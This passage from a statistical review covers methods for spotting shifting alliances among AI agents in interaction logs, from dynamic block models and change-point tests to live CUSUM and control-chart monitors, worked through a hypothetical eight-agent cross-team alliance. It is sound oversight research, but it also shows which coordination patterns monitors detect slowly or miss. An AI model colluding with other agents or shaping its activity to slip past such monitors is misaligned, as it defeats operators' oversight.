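The teams are visible in a single day but not in a single hour, so a method has to combine hours. This works only if *η* is above about 0.84, which means that an agent changes teams less than about once every ten hours. Combining hours works in the example because no agent ever changes teams.

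The threshold is exact only for very large, sparse networks, in which each agent has ties with a tiny fraction of the others. The running example has only 60 agents, and each has ties with about 13 per cent of the others each day, so these figures are approximate. Simulations with 512 nodes and 40 snapshots came close to the formula. Ghasemian and colleagues conjecture that no method can do better than chance below the threshold. Mathematicians have proved this for two equal groups in a single network. With more than four groups, a method might succeed below the threshold but take too long to be practical.

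Belief propagation, one of two algorithms that Ghasemian and colleagues tested, works down to the threshold. It repeatedly updates each agent's group probabilities using those of the agent's partners and the agent's own probabilities in the snapshots before and after. The calculation takes time roughly proportional to the number of ties and snapshots.

### Pooling snapshots while agents move

Lin and Lei studied records in which agents change groups gradually and no single snapshot has enough ties to show the groups. Their method, KD-SoS, estimates the groups at each time from a window of snapshots around it. For each snapshot, it squares the table of ties to count the partners each pair of agents has in common, then subtracts each agent's own number of ties from the diagonal. It sums the resulting tables over the window, clusters the agents by the main patterns in the total, and matches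 the groups to those of the previous snapshot.

Counting common partners works even when tie probabilities change abruptly. In one simulation, two groups had tie probabilities proportional to 0.62 inside and 0.22 between them in odd snapshots, and the reverse in even ones. Adding up the ties themselves across snapshots would give an average of 0.42 both inside and between groups, which would hide the difference. Counting common partners distinguishes the groups in both kinds of snapshot, because in each snapshot members of a group favour the same agents as one another.

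The window involves the usual trade-off between noise and lag. Lin and Lei showed that its best length is roughly proportional to

1/(*d*√*m*),

where *d* is the typical number of ties per agent in a snapshot and *m* is the probability that an agent moves between snapshots. If agents move four times as often, or have twice as many ties, the best window is half as long.

They also give a procedure for choosing the window length without knowing *m*. For each candidate length, the procedure compares the patterns before each snapshot with those after it, then picks the length at which they agree best. In simulations with 500 nodes, 50 snapshots and a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step, the best window reached five snapshots to either side, and the procedure chose six on average.

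The proof assumes that there are many more agents than snapshots, that the number of groups is known, and that each group remains a substantial share of the network. The running example has more snapshots than agents, and its alliance is small and does not exist before day 61. The result therefore applies better to agents drifting between established teams than to a small alliance forming.

### What an operator can read from the fit

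A fitted model estimates the probability that each agent belongs to each group on each day, the rates at which agents move between groups, and the tie probabilities. An operator can list the agents most likely to have moved, or track the tie probabilities on a control chart.

Matias and Miele applied the model to contacts among 27 French high-school students over four days. It found two close groups, a looser one, and a group of students with few contacts. Seven students stayed in the low-contact group throughout. Each close group had a permanent core, one of three students and the other of four, while other students joined and left. Nobody knew the true groups, so the example shows the kind of result the model gives but not how accurate it is.

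### Overlapping alliances

The model gives each agent one label at a time, but the eight allied agents belong both to their teams and to the alliance. If the analyst puts all eight into a new group on day 61, the higher tie probability on the 16 cross-team pairs raises the log-likelihood by about 5.2 a day. But the new group can have only one tie probability with the rest of team A, although half its members have 0.30 and the other half 0.05, and the same applies to team B. This lowers the log-likelihood by about 15.1 a day, so the model fits better if the analyst ignores the alliance.

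Mixed-membership models let an agent belong partly to several groups. In *Dynamic Mixed Membership Stochastic Block Model for Weighted Labeled Networks*, Poux-Médard, Velcin and Loudcher (2023) keep each agent's share of membership in each group close to its share at neighbouring times. They assume that nothing changes abruptly, so their method would tend to make a sudden alliance look gradual.

*Dynamic sparse graphs with overlapping communities* (Miscouridou, Panero and Laos, 2025) gives each agent a separate weight in every community. The expected number of interactions between two agents is the sum of the contributions from the communities they share. This lets the eight agents join the alliance without leaving their teams. However, two allied teammates would then share two communities. If the alliance raised contact between teammates as much as it does across teams, the model would predict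 a tie between them on 48 per cent of days, but the true figure in the running example stays at 30 per cent.

### Very small groups

An ordinary block model can represent the alliance exactly with five groups: the four allied agents of A, the rest of A, the four allied agents of B, the rest of B, and C. Over 30 days, this raises the log-likelihood by about 155. But going from three groups to five raises the ICL penalty by about 2,430, mostly because of the extra daily probabilities between groups. The extra parameters also raise the log-likelihood by a few hundred by fitting noise, but the total gain is still far smaller than the increase in the penalty, so selection by ICL would give three groups and miss the alliance.

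The analyst could reduce the penalty by holding all tie probabilities constant over time. Two of the five groups would then be empty until day 61, when the eight agents would move into them. The penalty for the extra groups would fall to about 114, but the gain would fall to about 96, because the model treats the eight moves on that day as separate, unlikely events. The two figures are close enough that chance would determine whether ICL selects the model with the alliance.

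These two versions also describe the alliance differently. If probabilities between groups can change, then in the best five-group fit no agent changes groups, and two groups of four begin to deal with each other more. An operator who checked only each agent's probability of having moved would see no change on day 61, even with the right five groups.

### Bursty traffic

The model assumes that ties on different days are independent once the labels are known, but bursty traffic violates this assumption. *Disentangling group and link persistence in Dynamic Stochastic Block models* (Barucca, Lillo and colleagues, 2017) studies networks in which each pair copies its previous state, tie or no tie, with probability *ξ* and otherwise draws a new state based on the current groups. A snapshot then contains many ties left over from earlier groups, which makes the current groups harder to find.

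If copying is common enough, an analyst who fits a single snapshot will find groups from the past. In a long record, this happens when

*η*²*ξ*/(1 − *ξ*) > 1.

If agents rarely move, *η* is close to 1 and the lag begins when pairs copy their previous state a little more than half the time. With *η* = 0.9 and *ξ* = 0.8, the formulas of Barucca and colleagues imply that the inferred groups would best match the groups of two snapshots earlier. With daily snapshots, an operator could then date a new alliance two days late, even without using a window.

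*Community detection in sparse time-evolving graphs with a dynamical Bethe-Hessian* (2020) describes a simple correction that deletes any tie that also appeared in the previous snapshot. This works in very sparse networks, where a repeated tie is almost certainly a copy. In the running example, the correction would delete 30 per cent of the ties within teams and only 5 per cent of those across teams, even though none of the deleted ties are copies.

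The duration of ties can also help identify groups if ties last longer inside groups than between them. *Random graph models for dynamic networks* (2016) reports simulations in which an algorithm that used tie duration found groups well below the usual threshold, but only with many snapshots.

### Agents that come and go

Most dynamic block models assume a fixed set of agents. Matias and Miele allow for absences by adding an "absent" label, but their model draws a returning agent's group independently of the one it left. If an operator restarts an agent after a day's pause, the model does not use the agent's earlier team to place it again.

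*Embedding Birth-Death Processes within a Dynamic Stochastic Block Model* (Bayolo Soler, Dávila Felipe and Gayraud, 2026) presents a model in which new members inherit a parent's group. This resembles the copying of an AI agent, although the model does not use the parent's identity, which a good agent log would record. Members never change groups, so the model can follow teams as they grow and shrink but cannot detect an agent that changes sides.

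## Dating changes in a completed record

After an incident, an operator may have the whole log and want to know when the agents' dealings changed. Statisticians call this problem offline change-point detection. The analyst can judge each candidate date using records from both before and after it, which a live monitor cannot do. Many offline methods compare the ties before and after a date without identifying groups.

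### The cumulative-sum contrast

An adjacency matrix is a table with a 1 for each pair of agents that has a tie and a 0 for each pair that does not. For a record of *T* snapshots split after snapshot *t*, the cumulative-sum contrast of a pair is

*C*(*t*) = √[*t*(*T* − *t*)/*T*] × (mean after *t* − mean up to *t*).

Each mean is the share of days on which the pair had a tie. The plain difference between the means is noisiest near the ends of the record, where one side contains few days. The square root corrects for this. If the pair's tie probability *q* stays constant, *C*(*t*) has variance *q*(1 − *q*) at every date, so an analyst can compare dates fairly.

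In the running example, the correct split is after day 60 of 90, where *t*(*T* − *t*)/*T* = 60 × 30/90 = 20. Each of the 16 allied pairs rises by 0.25, so its expected contrast is √20 × 0.25 = 1.12. The noise for such a pair has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the expected contrast is about five standard deviations.

To judge a date by the whole network, an analyst has to combine 1,770 contrasts. Rises would cancel falls in a plain sum, so analysts usually add the squares instead. The 16 allied pairs then contribute 16 × 1.12² ≈ 20. But squared errors don't cancel either, so each pair adds *q*(1 − *q*) on average even when nothing changes. These errors total about 177, and the analyst doesn't know the exact figure because it depends on every pair's tie probability.

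*Optimal Change Point Detection and Localization in Sparse Dynamic Networks* (Wang, Yu and Rinaldo, 2018) removes this bias by using two independent samples of the record. The method multiplies each pair's contrast in one sample by its contrast in the other, then adds the products. A real change has the same sign in both samples, so its product is positive on average, while the products of chance errors average zero because the errors agree in sign as often as they disagree. An analyst with only one log can put the odd days in one sample and the even days in the other.

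Splitting the record has a cost. Each sample has only 45 days, so the factor of 20 becomes 30 × 15/45 = 10, and the alliance contributes 10 instead of 20. The noise in the sum of products is about 5.3. If the analyst somehow knew the figure of 177, they could subtract it from the sum of squares for the undivided record, which would leave 20 against noise of about 7.5. The table gives both results, along with what the analyst could achieve by knowing where to look:

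| What the analyst compares before and after day 60 | Expected signal, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Total ties in the network | 1.3 |
| All 1,770 pairs, odd days against even days | 1.9 |
| All 1,770 pairs, with the noise level known | 2.7 |
| Total ties among the eight members | 9.9 |
| Total ties on the 16 cross-team pairs | 20.5 |

A search over all dates makes many comparisons, any of which could look significant by chance, so the threshold must be about three standard deviations to keep false findings near 5 per cent. At that threshold, a comparison of the whole network would miss the alliance more often than not, though anyone who knew the eight members would find it easily. The record contains enough evidence to find it even without that knowledge. Among the 70 million possible alliances of this kind, the largest contrast expected by chance at this split is about six or seven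 standard deviations, far below the alliance's 20.5.

The odd-even split also depends heavily on the days being independent. If each pair's ties had a correlation of 0.05 from one day to the next, the two samples would share some of their errors, and the products would add up to about 18 even without a change, which is more than the alliance contributes. An analyst with a bursty log should measure this correlation first and, if necessary, leave gaps between the days of the two samples.

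### Binary segmentation

A record may contain several changes. Binary segmentation finds the date with the largest contrast, splits the record there if the contrast exceeds a threshold, and repeats the search on each part until no contrast exceeds the threshold.

This simple version can miss an alliance that forms and later dissolves. Suppose the alliance lasted from day 31 to day 60. At a split after day 30, the later part would mix 30 allied days with 30 ordinary ones, and the alliance would contribute only 5 to the sum of squares. Within days 1 to 60 alone, it would contribute 15 at the same split. Network binary segmentation, the algorithm of Wang, Yu and Rinaldo, therefore draws many random stretches of the record and computes the contrast within each. It picks the date with the largest sum of products in any stretch, then repeats the search on both sides of that date. It also trims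 the ends of each stretch to avoid counting a nearby change it has already found.

The proofs assume a fixed set of agents, independent snapshots, and independent ties within each snapshot. Every pair may have its own tie probability, so the agents need not form groups. Wang, Yu and Rinaldo also calculated when dating is possible. Let *κ*² be the sum of squared changes in the adjacency matrix's tie probabilities, *Δ* the shortest gap between changes, *n* the number of agents, *ρ* the highest tie probability and *T* the number of snapshots. If *κ*²*Δ* is below about *nρ*/33, no method can date every such change reliably. Their algorithm succeeds if *κ*²*Δ* is above a constant times *nρ* log²(*T*).

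The matrix lists each pair twice, so *κ*² = 2 for the alliance, and *κ*²*Δ* = 60. This value falls between the lower limit of 0.5 and the upper limit, which is at least 365, so the theory neither rules out finding the alliance nor guarantees it.

### Other ways to compare the two sides

Some methods compare fitted models instead of individual pairs. Peel and Clauset use a tree whose leaves are the agents and whose branching points are nested communities. As *An Approach for Detecting Dynamic Communities in Social Networks* (2022) explains, they fit one model with a change at a given time and another with no change, then use a Bayesian test to choose between them. The fitted tree also shows what kind of change occurred. The method is slow on large networks because it simulates many records to calibrate each test. *Hierarchical Change Point Detection on Dynamic Networks* (2017) reports speeding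 it up by as much as 60 times with a framework that treats changes to one community separately from changes to the whole network.

Spectral methods reduce each snapshot to a short list of numbers. LAD, a method by Huang and colleagues, uses the network's Laplacian, a table with each agent's number of ties on the diagonal and −1 for each tie elsewhere. The singular values of this table summarise its main patterns and serve as the snapshot's signature. An analyst can then look for dates when the signature changes.

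LAD has a serious limitation for detecting shifting alliances, because a signature of this kind does not depend on which agent is which. Suppose the alliance dissolved on day 75 and eight other agents, again four from A and four from B, formed an identical one the same day. Although 32 pairs would have changed, the singular values would follow the same distribution before and after, so LAD could not detect the switch.

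*Spectral Dynamics of DeepWalk Embeddings for Dynamic Network Change-Point Detection* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a position based on random walks through the network. It aligns the positions between snapshots, averages them over all agents, and applies a cumulative sum to the averages. Averaging could hide an alliance between two teams, because the members from each team would move towards the other team and these opposite movements could cancel out.

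*KAP-CPD* scores how similar two networks are using functions called kernels. For each candidate date, it uses two kernels to calculate the average similarity among the earlier snapshots and among the later ones, then measures how far these four averages are from what they would be if the snapshots were in random order. It then shuffles the snapshots 1,000 times to see how often chance gives a result at least as large. The shuffling requires no model of the network, but it assumes that every order of the snapshots is equally likely when nothing changes. Bursts and working rhythms violate this assumption.

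One kernel compares networks tie by tie, and the other counts small patterns such as triangles, regardless of which agents form them. In simulations, each kernel did well on some changes and had almost no power on others, while the combination performed nearly as well as the better one. Neither is well suited to detecting the alliance in the running example. Two ordinary days differ on about 353 pairs, with a standard deviation of 16, while an ordinary day and an allied day differ on about 357.

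### Changes that touch few pairs

Only 16 of the 1,770 pairs change when the alliance forms, and the other 1,754 just add noise. An analyst can remove most of this noise by screening, which means keeping only the pairs with large contrasts. In the running example, about 14 of the 16 allied pairs rise by more than three standard deviations of their own noise at day 60, and so do about six of the other 1,754 pairs.

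An analyst can't simply add up the contrasts that pass the screen, because they passed partly by chance. The safest remedy is to use one sample to choose the pairs and other samples to measure the change.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MOSAIC*, combine screening with smoothing. Their test works as follows:

1. Divide the record into odd and even snapshots.
2. In each half, average the first *τ* snapshots and the last *τ*.
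3. Smooth the late average by keeping only its few strongest patterns, and subtract it from the early average.
4. Multiply the results from the two halves, pair by pair.
5. Add the products over all pairs, and separately over the pairs that pass a screen.
6. Divide each sum by its estimated noise, and compare the larger with the normal distribution.

Smoothing helps because agents in the same group behave alike, so an estimate for one pair can use data from many others. The test repeats these steps for a few values of *τ*, each double the last. It screens pairs using the full record, because a separate third sample would leave less data for the other steps. With this choice, the theory requires that few of the changed pairs have medium-sized changes, since those could pass the screen in one sample and fail it in another.

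Fan and colleagues showed that the signal a test needs grows with the number of agents affected, not with the number in the network. For an alliance of eight among 60 agents, this suggests that the required signal is 7.5 times smaller. However, their theoretical test is only guaranteed to come within a factor of 1 + log *n* of the minimum signal (about 5 for 60 agents), so the guaranteed gain is modest in a network this small.

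In one set of simulations, 150 agents had ties with probability 0.03 over 120 snapshots, and the probability rose within a small group halfway through. Fan and colleagues compared their test with an earlier one by Enikeeva and Klopp, which smooths but does not screen:

| Agents affected | New tie probability among them | MOSAIC detects a change | Earlier test detects a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.4% | 0.4% |
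| 5 | 0.123 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.096 | 41.6% | 5.2% |
| 15 | 0.084 | 77.2% | 26.6% |
| 20 | 0.076 | 87.2% | 53.4% |
| 40 | 0.063 | 99.4% | 99.8% |

The earlier test was much stricter, with a tenth as many false findings (first row), which explains some of MOSAIC's advantage. Even MOSAIC nearly always missed a fourfold rise among five agents. The alliance in the running example should be easier to detect, since each of its pairs changes by about five standard deviations, compared with three in the five-agent test. But the example falls outside the conditions of the theory, which assumes rare ties and far fewer snapshots than agents.

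MOSAIC tests whether a change occurred but does not date it. Fan and colleagues applied it to 30 years of co-authorship among 1,998 statisticians, with only 96 ties a year on average. The test statistic was 3.9, well above the threshold of 2.2, and they date the change to 1999. But the test compares an early period with a late one, so a change in any of several years between them could have produced the same result. Their separate finding that more authors became central to the network around 1999 is better evidence for the date.

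### Local and global changes

A shift in alliances is a local change, meaning that it alters the behaviour of a few agents or pairs, whereas a global change alters a tendency of the whole network, such as the number of ties or triangles.

Wang, Jauch and Loyal (2026), in *A generalized Bayesian method for identifying local and global changepoints*, look for both kinds by treating the search as a classification problem. If a date is a real change point, a classifier should be able to determine whether a single day's network comes from before or after it. In the running example, the best possible classifier would count ties on the 16 allied pairs and label any day with three or more as allied. It would correctly classify about 96 per cent of ordinary days and 90 per cent of allied ones.

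The method estimates the pairs and the dates together because neither is known in advance. Each period between changes has a score with two parts. The local part gives every pair of agents a coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the pairs that have ties. The global part is a weighted sum of summary statistics, such as the numbers of ties and triangles. The prior distribution favours a few simple patterns and allows all of an agent's coefficients to be exactly zero, so the result can single out a small set of agents. Another prior favours evenly spaced dates and sets a minimum length for each period, which makes very short alliances harder to find.

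The method uses this classifier instead of a full model of the network, so it does not depend on assumptions about how ties form. Its computing time grows with the number of ties, not the number of possible pairs, so it suits sparse logs.

Wang, Jauch and Loyal tested it on records of 50 agents and 300 snapshots with two changes, 50 records for each scenario. The table shows how often each method found the right number of changes:

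| What changed | Full method | Ties only | Summaries only | Network binary segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents swapped communities | 76% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 agents shifted position | 96% | 96% | 66% | 100% |
| Tie and triangle tendencies of the whole network | 98% | 0% | 94% | 60% |
| Tie rates within and between communities | 100% | 88% | 96% | 0% |

The summaries could not reveal a swap of communities, because the number of ties stayed the same. The version that used only ties missed changes across the whole network in which no particular pair stood out. An operator who doesn't know which kind of change to expect should therefore use both summaries and ties.

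These local changes still affected a much larger share of pairs than the alliance does. When 20 agents swapped communities, the tie probability changed for 600 of the 1,225 pairs. The alliance changes less than 1 per cent of pairs, so the high success rates may not apply to it.

The fitted coefficients can help an operator see what caused the change at an estimated date. When Wang, Jauch and Loyal first analyzed e-mails from Enron, they found a change that turned out to be one employee switching to a different e-mail address, so they merged each employee's addresses and ran the analysis again. With only the date, someone could easily have linked the change to an event at the company. AI agents that change identifiers would cause the same error.

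### Choosing the number of changes

In binary segmentation, the threshold determines how many change dates are reported. The theory gives a range for the threshold, but the range depends on unknown constants and on the size of the smallest change, so users often rely on default settings. *KAP-CPD* shows how risky this is. On records with no change, network binary segmentation at its default settings reported a change in 23 to 31 per cent of cases in three of four scenarios, and in 0.1 per cent in the fourth. One of the three scenarios had fully independent ties and snapshots, so violated assumptions cannot explain all the errors. The kernel method's false-alarm rate was 4 to 6 per cent in all four.

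Network binary segmentation also scored 0 per cent in two rows of the previous table because it consistently found too many changes. An operator can set a better threshold by simulating records with no changes from a fitted block model, running the full search on each, and choosing a value that only 5 per cent of them exceed. The simulated records should have the same day-to-day correlation as the log.

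A test that gives a probability for each date avoids the arbitrary threshold, but the chance of error still grows with each further test. If an analyst finds one real change and then tests the parts of the record before and after it at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false date is nearly 10 per cent.

Wang, Jauch and Loyal choose the number of changes by prediction. They fit more changes than they expect to need and hold back a regular sample of snapshots, such as every fifth one. They keep a date only if the classifier does clearly better than chance at telling apart the held-back snapshots on either side of that date. They then refit the whole record with the number of dates they kept. The procedure gives a probability for each possible number, so it also shows when the number is uncertain. For the Enron e-mails, four was the most probable number, but several others remained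 plausible.

### How exact a date can be

An analyst who knew the 16 allied pairs and both tie probabilities could choose the most likely date for the alliance and be exactly right about 85 per cent of the time. Most of the errors would be of a day or two.

Comparing the whole network dates the change much less precisely. Splitting the record after day 55 instead of day 60 lowers the alliance's expected contribution to the score from 20 to 16. Chance differences between the scores for those two dates have a standard deviation of about 5, so the highest score can easily fall several days from the true date.

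Wang, Yu and Rinaldo improve the dates in a second step called local refinement. For each date, they smooth the contrast from one sample to estimate which pairs changed and by how much. Using this estimate as a template, they reduce each snapshot in the other sample to a single number, then look for the best date in that series. The remaining error is at most a constant times *ρ* log²(*T*)/*κ*². For the alliance, this bound is about three days times the constant, but the theory does not specify the constant precisely enough to give a figure in days. A longer record barely helps, because days far from a change provide little information about exactly when it happened.

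The method of Wang, Jauch and Loyal gives a 95 per cent credible interval for the date of each change. It calculates these intervals as if the number of changes were known, so they understate the uncertainty when that number is in doubt. Repeating the analysis with other plausible numbers shows which dates persist.

### When the change is gradual

Nearly all of these methods assume that tie probabilities stay constant between sudden changes. Alliances may form slowly, in which case no single date for the change is correct.

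If the tie probability of the 16 pairs rises steadily from 0.05 on day 45 to 0.30 on day 75, the best split, near day 58, contributes about 13 to the sum of squares instead of 20. Even if the noise level is known, this is only 1.8 standard deviations, so a comparison of the whole network would usually miss the change.

An analyst who knew the 16 pairs would have the opposite problem. Binary segmentation would find a strong contrast near day 58. It would then search days 1 to 58 and often add a second date near day 49, because the probability is still rising at the end of that period. Both dates come from approximating a slope with steps, and nothing special happened on either day. A longer record or more pairs would give the method enough evidence to add more steps.

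Several change dates close together suggest a gradual shift if the changes are all in the same direction and involve the same pairs of agents. The analyst can check by plotting the daily ties for those pairs and seeing whether a steady rise or a single step fits better. If the steady rise fits better, it is more accurate to report the period over which the alliance formed than any one date.

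## Raising alarms while the agents are still running

Each evening, a live monitor has to raise an alarm or wait for one more snapshot.

### Four update rules

Suppose first that an operator already suspects the eight agents in the running example and watches their 16 cross-team pairs. These pairs have 0.8 ties a day on average before the alliance forms and 4.8 after.

The simplest detector is the Shewhart chart, which comes from industrial quality control. It raises an alarm if today's count *x*ₜ falls outside

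*μ* ± *Lσ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation from a quiet baseline period. A larger *L* makes it more cautious. Wilson, Stevens and Woodall (2016), in *Modeling and Detecting Change in Temporal Networks*, use *L* = 3, which gives one false alarm in about 370 snapshots if the count follows a normal distribution. Small counts do not. For the 16 pairs the upper limit is 3.4 ties, and chance produces four or more ties about once in 143 days.

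The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart adds memory. Its update rule is

*z*ₜ = *λx*ₜ + (1 − *λ*)*z*ₜ₋₁,

which is the fading average described earlier with *γ* = 1 − *λ*. The limits settle at *μ* ± *Lσ*√[*λ*/(2 − *λ*)]. Wilson and colleagues cite advice to set *λ* between 0.05 and 0.25. With the popular value of 0.2, the limits are a third as wide as those of a Shewhart chart with the same *L*. The EWMA chart is better at finding small, lasting shifts and slower to react to large, sudden ones, so they suggest running both.

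Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up evidence instead of averaging counts:

*S*ₜ = max(*S*ₜ₋₁, 0) + *ℓ*ₜ.

Here *ℓ*ₜ is the logarithm of how many times likelier today's ties are after the change than before it. The detector raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *b*, so a higher *b* requires stronger evidence. In the running example, each tie among the 16 pairs adds ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79 to the sum, and each missing tie subtracts 0.31. A day needs at least three ties to raise the sum. On average, an ordinary day lowers it by 3.2 and an allied day raises it by 5.2. Restarting from zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that would delay detection of a new alliance.

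A threshold of *b* guarantees an average run length of at least *e*ᵇ, so *b* = 6.9 guarantees about 1,000 days. The actual average here is about 5,000 days, mainly because the sum moves in large steps and overshoots the threshold. The table compares this CUSUM with Shewhart charts at three limits. One snapshot to the alarm means an alarm at the end of day 61.

| Rule for the 16 pairs | Average run length, days | Average snapshots to the alarm |
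|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, alarm at 4 ties | 143 | 1.3 |
| Shewhart, alarm at 5 ties | 1,170 | 1.8 |
| Shewhart, alarm at 6 ties | 12,000 | 2.9 |
| CUSUM, *b* = 6.9 | 5,000 | 1.9 |

The CUSUM is nearly as quick as the five-tie chart, with about a quarter as many false alarms.

Bayesian online detection calculates the probability that a change has already happened. It requires an assumed chance *h* of a change on any given day. If *O* is the odds of a change and *R*ₜ is today's likelihood ratio (*e* to the power *ℓ*ₜ), the update is

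*O*ₜ = *R*ₜ × (*O*ₜ₋₁ + *h*)/(1 − *h*).

With *h* = 0.001 and odds near zero, a day with five ties among the 16 pairs raises the probability of a change to 21 per cent, and a second such day raises it to 99 per cent. A smaller *h* or a higher alarm threshold makes the detector more cautious. If the operator sets the threshold at 95 per cent, at most one alarm in 20 should be false, provided that *h* and the model of the ties are both right.

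A more general version does not need to know the new tie rates. It keeps a probability for every possible length of the current run, meaning the number of days since the last change. Each day, a run either continues, with probability 1 − *h*, or ends in a new change. The detector then reweights each possible run by how well the data collected during it predicted today's network.

### The limit on delay

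No detector can be both arbitrarily quick and arbitrarily free of false alarms. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for long run lengths, the delay is at least about

ln(average run length)/*D*,

where *D* is the information per snapshot. *D* is the average of *ℓ*ₜ after the change, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its unit is the nat. One nat of evidence makes a change about 2.7 times as likely, relative to no change, as it was before. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the limit to errors in text from language models, explains it as a budget: a detector has to collect ln(run length) nats before it may stop, and each snapshot supplies *D* of them. The CUSUM reaches the limit as the run length grows.

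For a run length of 1,000 days, the budget is ln(1,000) = 6.9 nats. Each allied pair supplies

0.30 × ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.95) = 0.324 nats a day,

so the 16 pairs supply 5.2 nats and the limit is 6.9/5.2 = 1.3 days. The formula is only approximate for delays this short, since a daily monitor can't raise an alarm partway through a snapshot.

| What the monitor watches | Nats a day | Days, run length 1,000 | Extra days, run length 10,000 |
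|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 pairs, as the alliance forms | 5.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| The 16 pairs, as the alliance dissolves | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| All ties between teams A and B | 0.42 | 16 | 5 |
| All ties in the network | 0.045 | 150 | 51 |

An operator who watches only the total number of ties would therefore wait about 150 days for an alarm, five times the alliance's recorded duration. The last column shows the added delay from making false alarms ten times rarer. This always requires another 2.3 nats of evidence, which takes less than half a day to collect from the right pairs but seven weeks from the total.

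The end of an alliance takes longer to detect than the start of one because the evidence is missing ties. An allied pair has no tie on 70 per cent of days, so one missing tie is weak evidence that the alliance has ended. A new tie between agents that rarely deal with each other is much stronger evidence that one has formed.

The information grows with the number of pairs that change. *Dynamic change-point detection using similarity networks* (Cao and Xie, 2016) studies faulty sensors that stop resembling the others, where every link between a faulty sensor and a normal one adds information. Similarly, an agent that transfers from team A to team B changes its tie rate with 19 old teammates and 20 new ones. Together these changes supply 10.3 nats a day, twice as much as the alliance of eight.

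An operator who is uncertain about normal behaviour gets less information from the same data. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) extends the limit to cases where the operator knows only a range of possible distributions before the change. The detector then has to rule out the distribution in that range closest to the new behaviour. If the operator knew only that the normal rate for the 16 pairs was between 0.05 and 0.10, the pairs would supply 2.5 nats a day and the limit would rise to 2.8 days.

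*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes two measures of delay. Lorden's takes the worst case over everything that might have happened before the change, while Moshe Pollak's takes the average over those histories. The same limit holds for both. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Lorden's work, it also holds for dependent data under certain conditions, provided *D* is the long-run average of the evidence per snapshot.

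### When the members are unknown

An operator usually doesn't know which 16 pairs to watch. *Optimality of Graph Scanning Statistic for Online Community Detection* (Xie and Xie, 2021) analyses a detector that computes the evidence for every possible group and every recent starting date, and raises an alarm if the largest value exceeds the threshold. The paper's bound on the chance of a false alarm is proportional to the number of candidate groups, so the threshold has to rise by the logarithm of that number to cancel the increase.

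For the 70 million possible alliances in the running example, that logarithm is 18. The budget rises from 6.9 to 25 nats, and the delay from 1.3 days to about 5. If the operator knew only that the group had eight members from anywhere in the network, there would be 2.6 billion candidates, which would add just 3.6 nats to the budget and 0.7 days to the delay.

This penalty is a heuristic, not part of the proven limit. Xie and Xie proved that their detector reaches Lorden's limit as the run length grows while the network stays the same size. The fixed 18 nats then become negligible beside the logarithm of the run length, but at a run length of 1,000 days they are more than twice that logarithm. The bound also adds up the false-alarm chances of all the groups as if no two groups could raise a false alarm together. Two groups that share seven members nearly always give similar evidence, so the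 penalty needed for searching all the groups may be smaller.

In their simulations, a community of five nodes emerged in networks of 20 and 50 nodes as the probability of a tie between its members rose from 0.2 to 0.5. The detection delay was longer in the larger network, as expected given the penalty.

The maximum is also hard to compute, because there is no known fast way to find the densest group of a given size. Xie and Xie use a quick approximation that starts from the agents with the most ties. In the running example, that would favour agents that were busy with their own teams, so it would be better to count only ties beyond those the block model predicts. *Sequential Changepoint Approach for Online Community Detection* (2014) reports that exhaustive search detects best but takes exponential time, and offers a faster method that relies on the community being small.

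### Control charts on a fitted block model

Watching the tie rates between known groups also avoids the search. Wilson and colleagues fit a degree-corrected block model with the groups held fixed, then chart the estimated tie rate for each pair of groups and how much activity varies among the agents within each group.

Shewhart charts were tested on simulated networks with two equal communities, with tie rates of 0.2 within each community and 0.1 between them. Each setting was run 1,000 times. The table gives the average number of snapshots until the most relevant chart signaled, using control limits based on 1,000 baseline networks. The networks in the table had 100 nodes, and results for the two community changes were similar with 50 and 500 nodes.

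| Change | Snapshots to a signal |
|---|---|
| None (four charts) | 317 to 447 |
| Rate inside one community rises by 0.01 | 134 |
| Rate inside one community rises by 0.05 | 9.9 |
| Rate inside one community rises by 0.10 | 2.2 |
| The two communities merge | 1.7 |
| One community splits in two | 34 |

The charts detected a merger almost at once but took 20 times as long to detect a split. Wilson and colleagues conclude that their method may not be suitable for splits. An operator relying on the charts could therefore take much longer to notice one team breaking apart than two teams joining forces.

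The first row applies to each chart separately. If the four charts were independent, together they would give a false alarm about once every 94 snapshots.

In the running example, a Shewhart chart of the daily number of ties between teams A and B has a mean of 20, a standard deviation of 4.4 and an upper limit of 33. The alliance raises the mean to only 24, so the chart would take about 40 days to signal. An EWMA chart with *λ* = 0.2 would have an upper limit of 24.4. Its averaged count would settle around 24, just below the limit, and ordinary variation would soon push it over.

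Wilson and colleagues also charted how often US senators voted alike from 1867 to 2015, with the first 25 Congresses as the baseline. The charts signalled unusual agreement between the parties from 1969 to 1977, and the EWMA charts signalled unusual unity within each party in the 104th Congress, which began in 1995. The Shewhart charts could never have signalled a fall in the voting rates, because voting varied so much during the baseline period that the charts' lower limits for those rates were below zero.

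### An online method for whole networks

Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal network online change point localisation*, need neither known groups nor known tie rates. Their method is a live version of the cumulative-sum contrast used for completed records:

1. Put the odd snapshots in one sample and the even ones in another.
2. In each sample, compare the average network over the latest 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on snapshots with the average over all earlier ones.
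3. Smooth the contrast from one sample by keeping only its strongest patterns.
4. Measure how closely the contrast from the other sample agrees with it. Raise an alarm if the smoothed contrast is large enough and the agreement exceeds a threshold.

Doubling the lengths keeps the work small, since day 1,000 requires only about nine comparisons.

The method offers two alternative guarantees. The first limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to *α*, however long the monitor runs. Its threshold grows with time *t* in proportion to the square root of ln(*t*/*α*). The second keeps the average run length before a false alarm to at least *γ*, using a constant threshold proportional to the square root of ln *γ*. The two give detection delays of the same order if *γ* is about *Δ*/*α*, where *Δ* is the number of snapshots before the change. For a change after day 60 and *α* = 0.05, this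 is a run length of 1,200 days.

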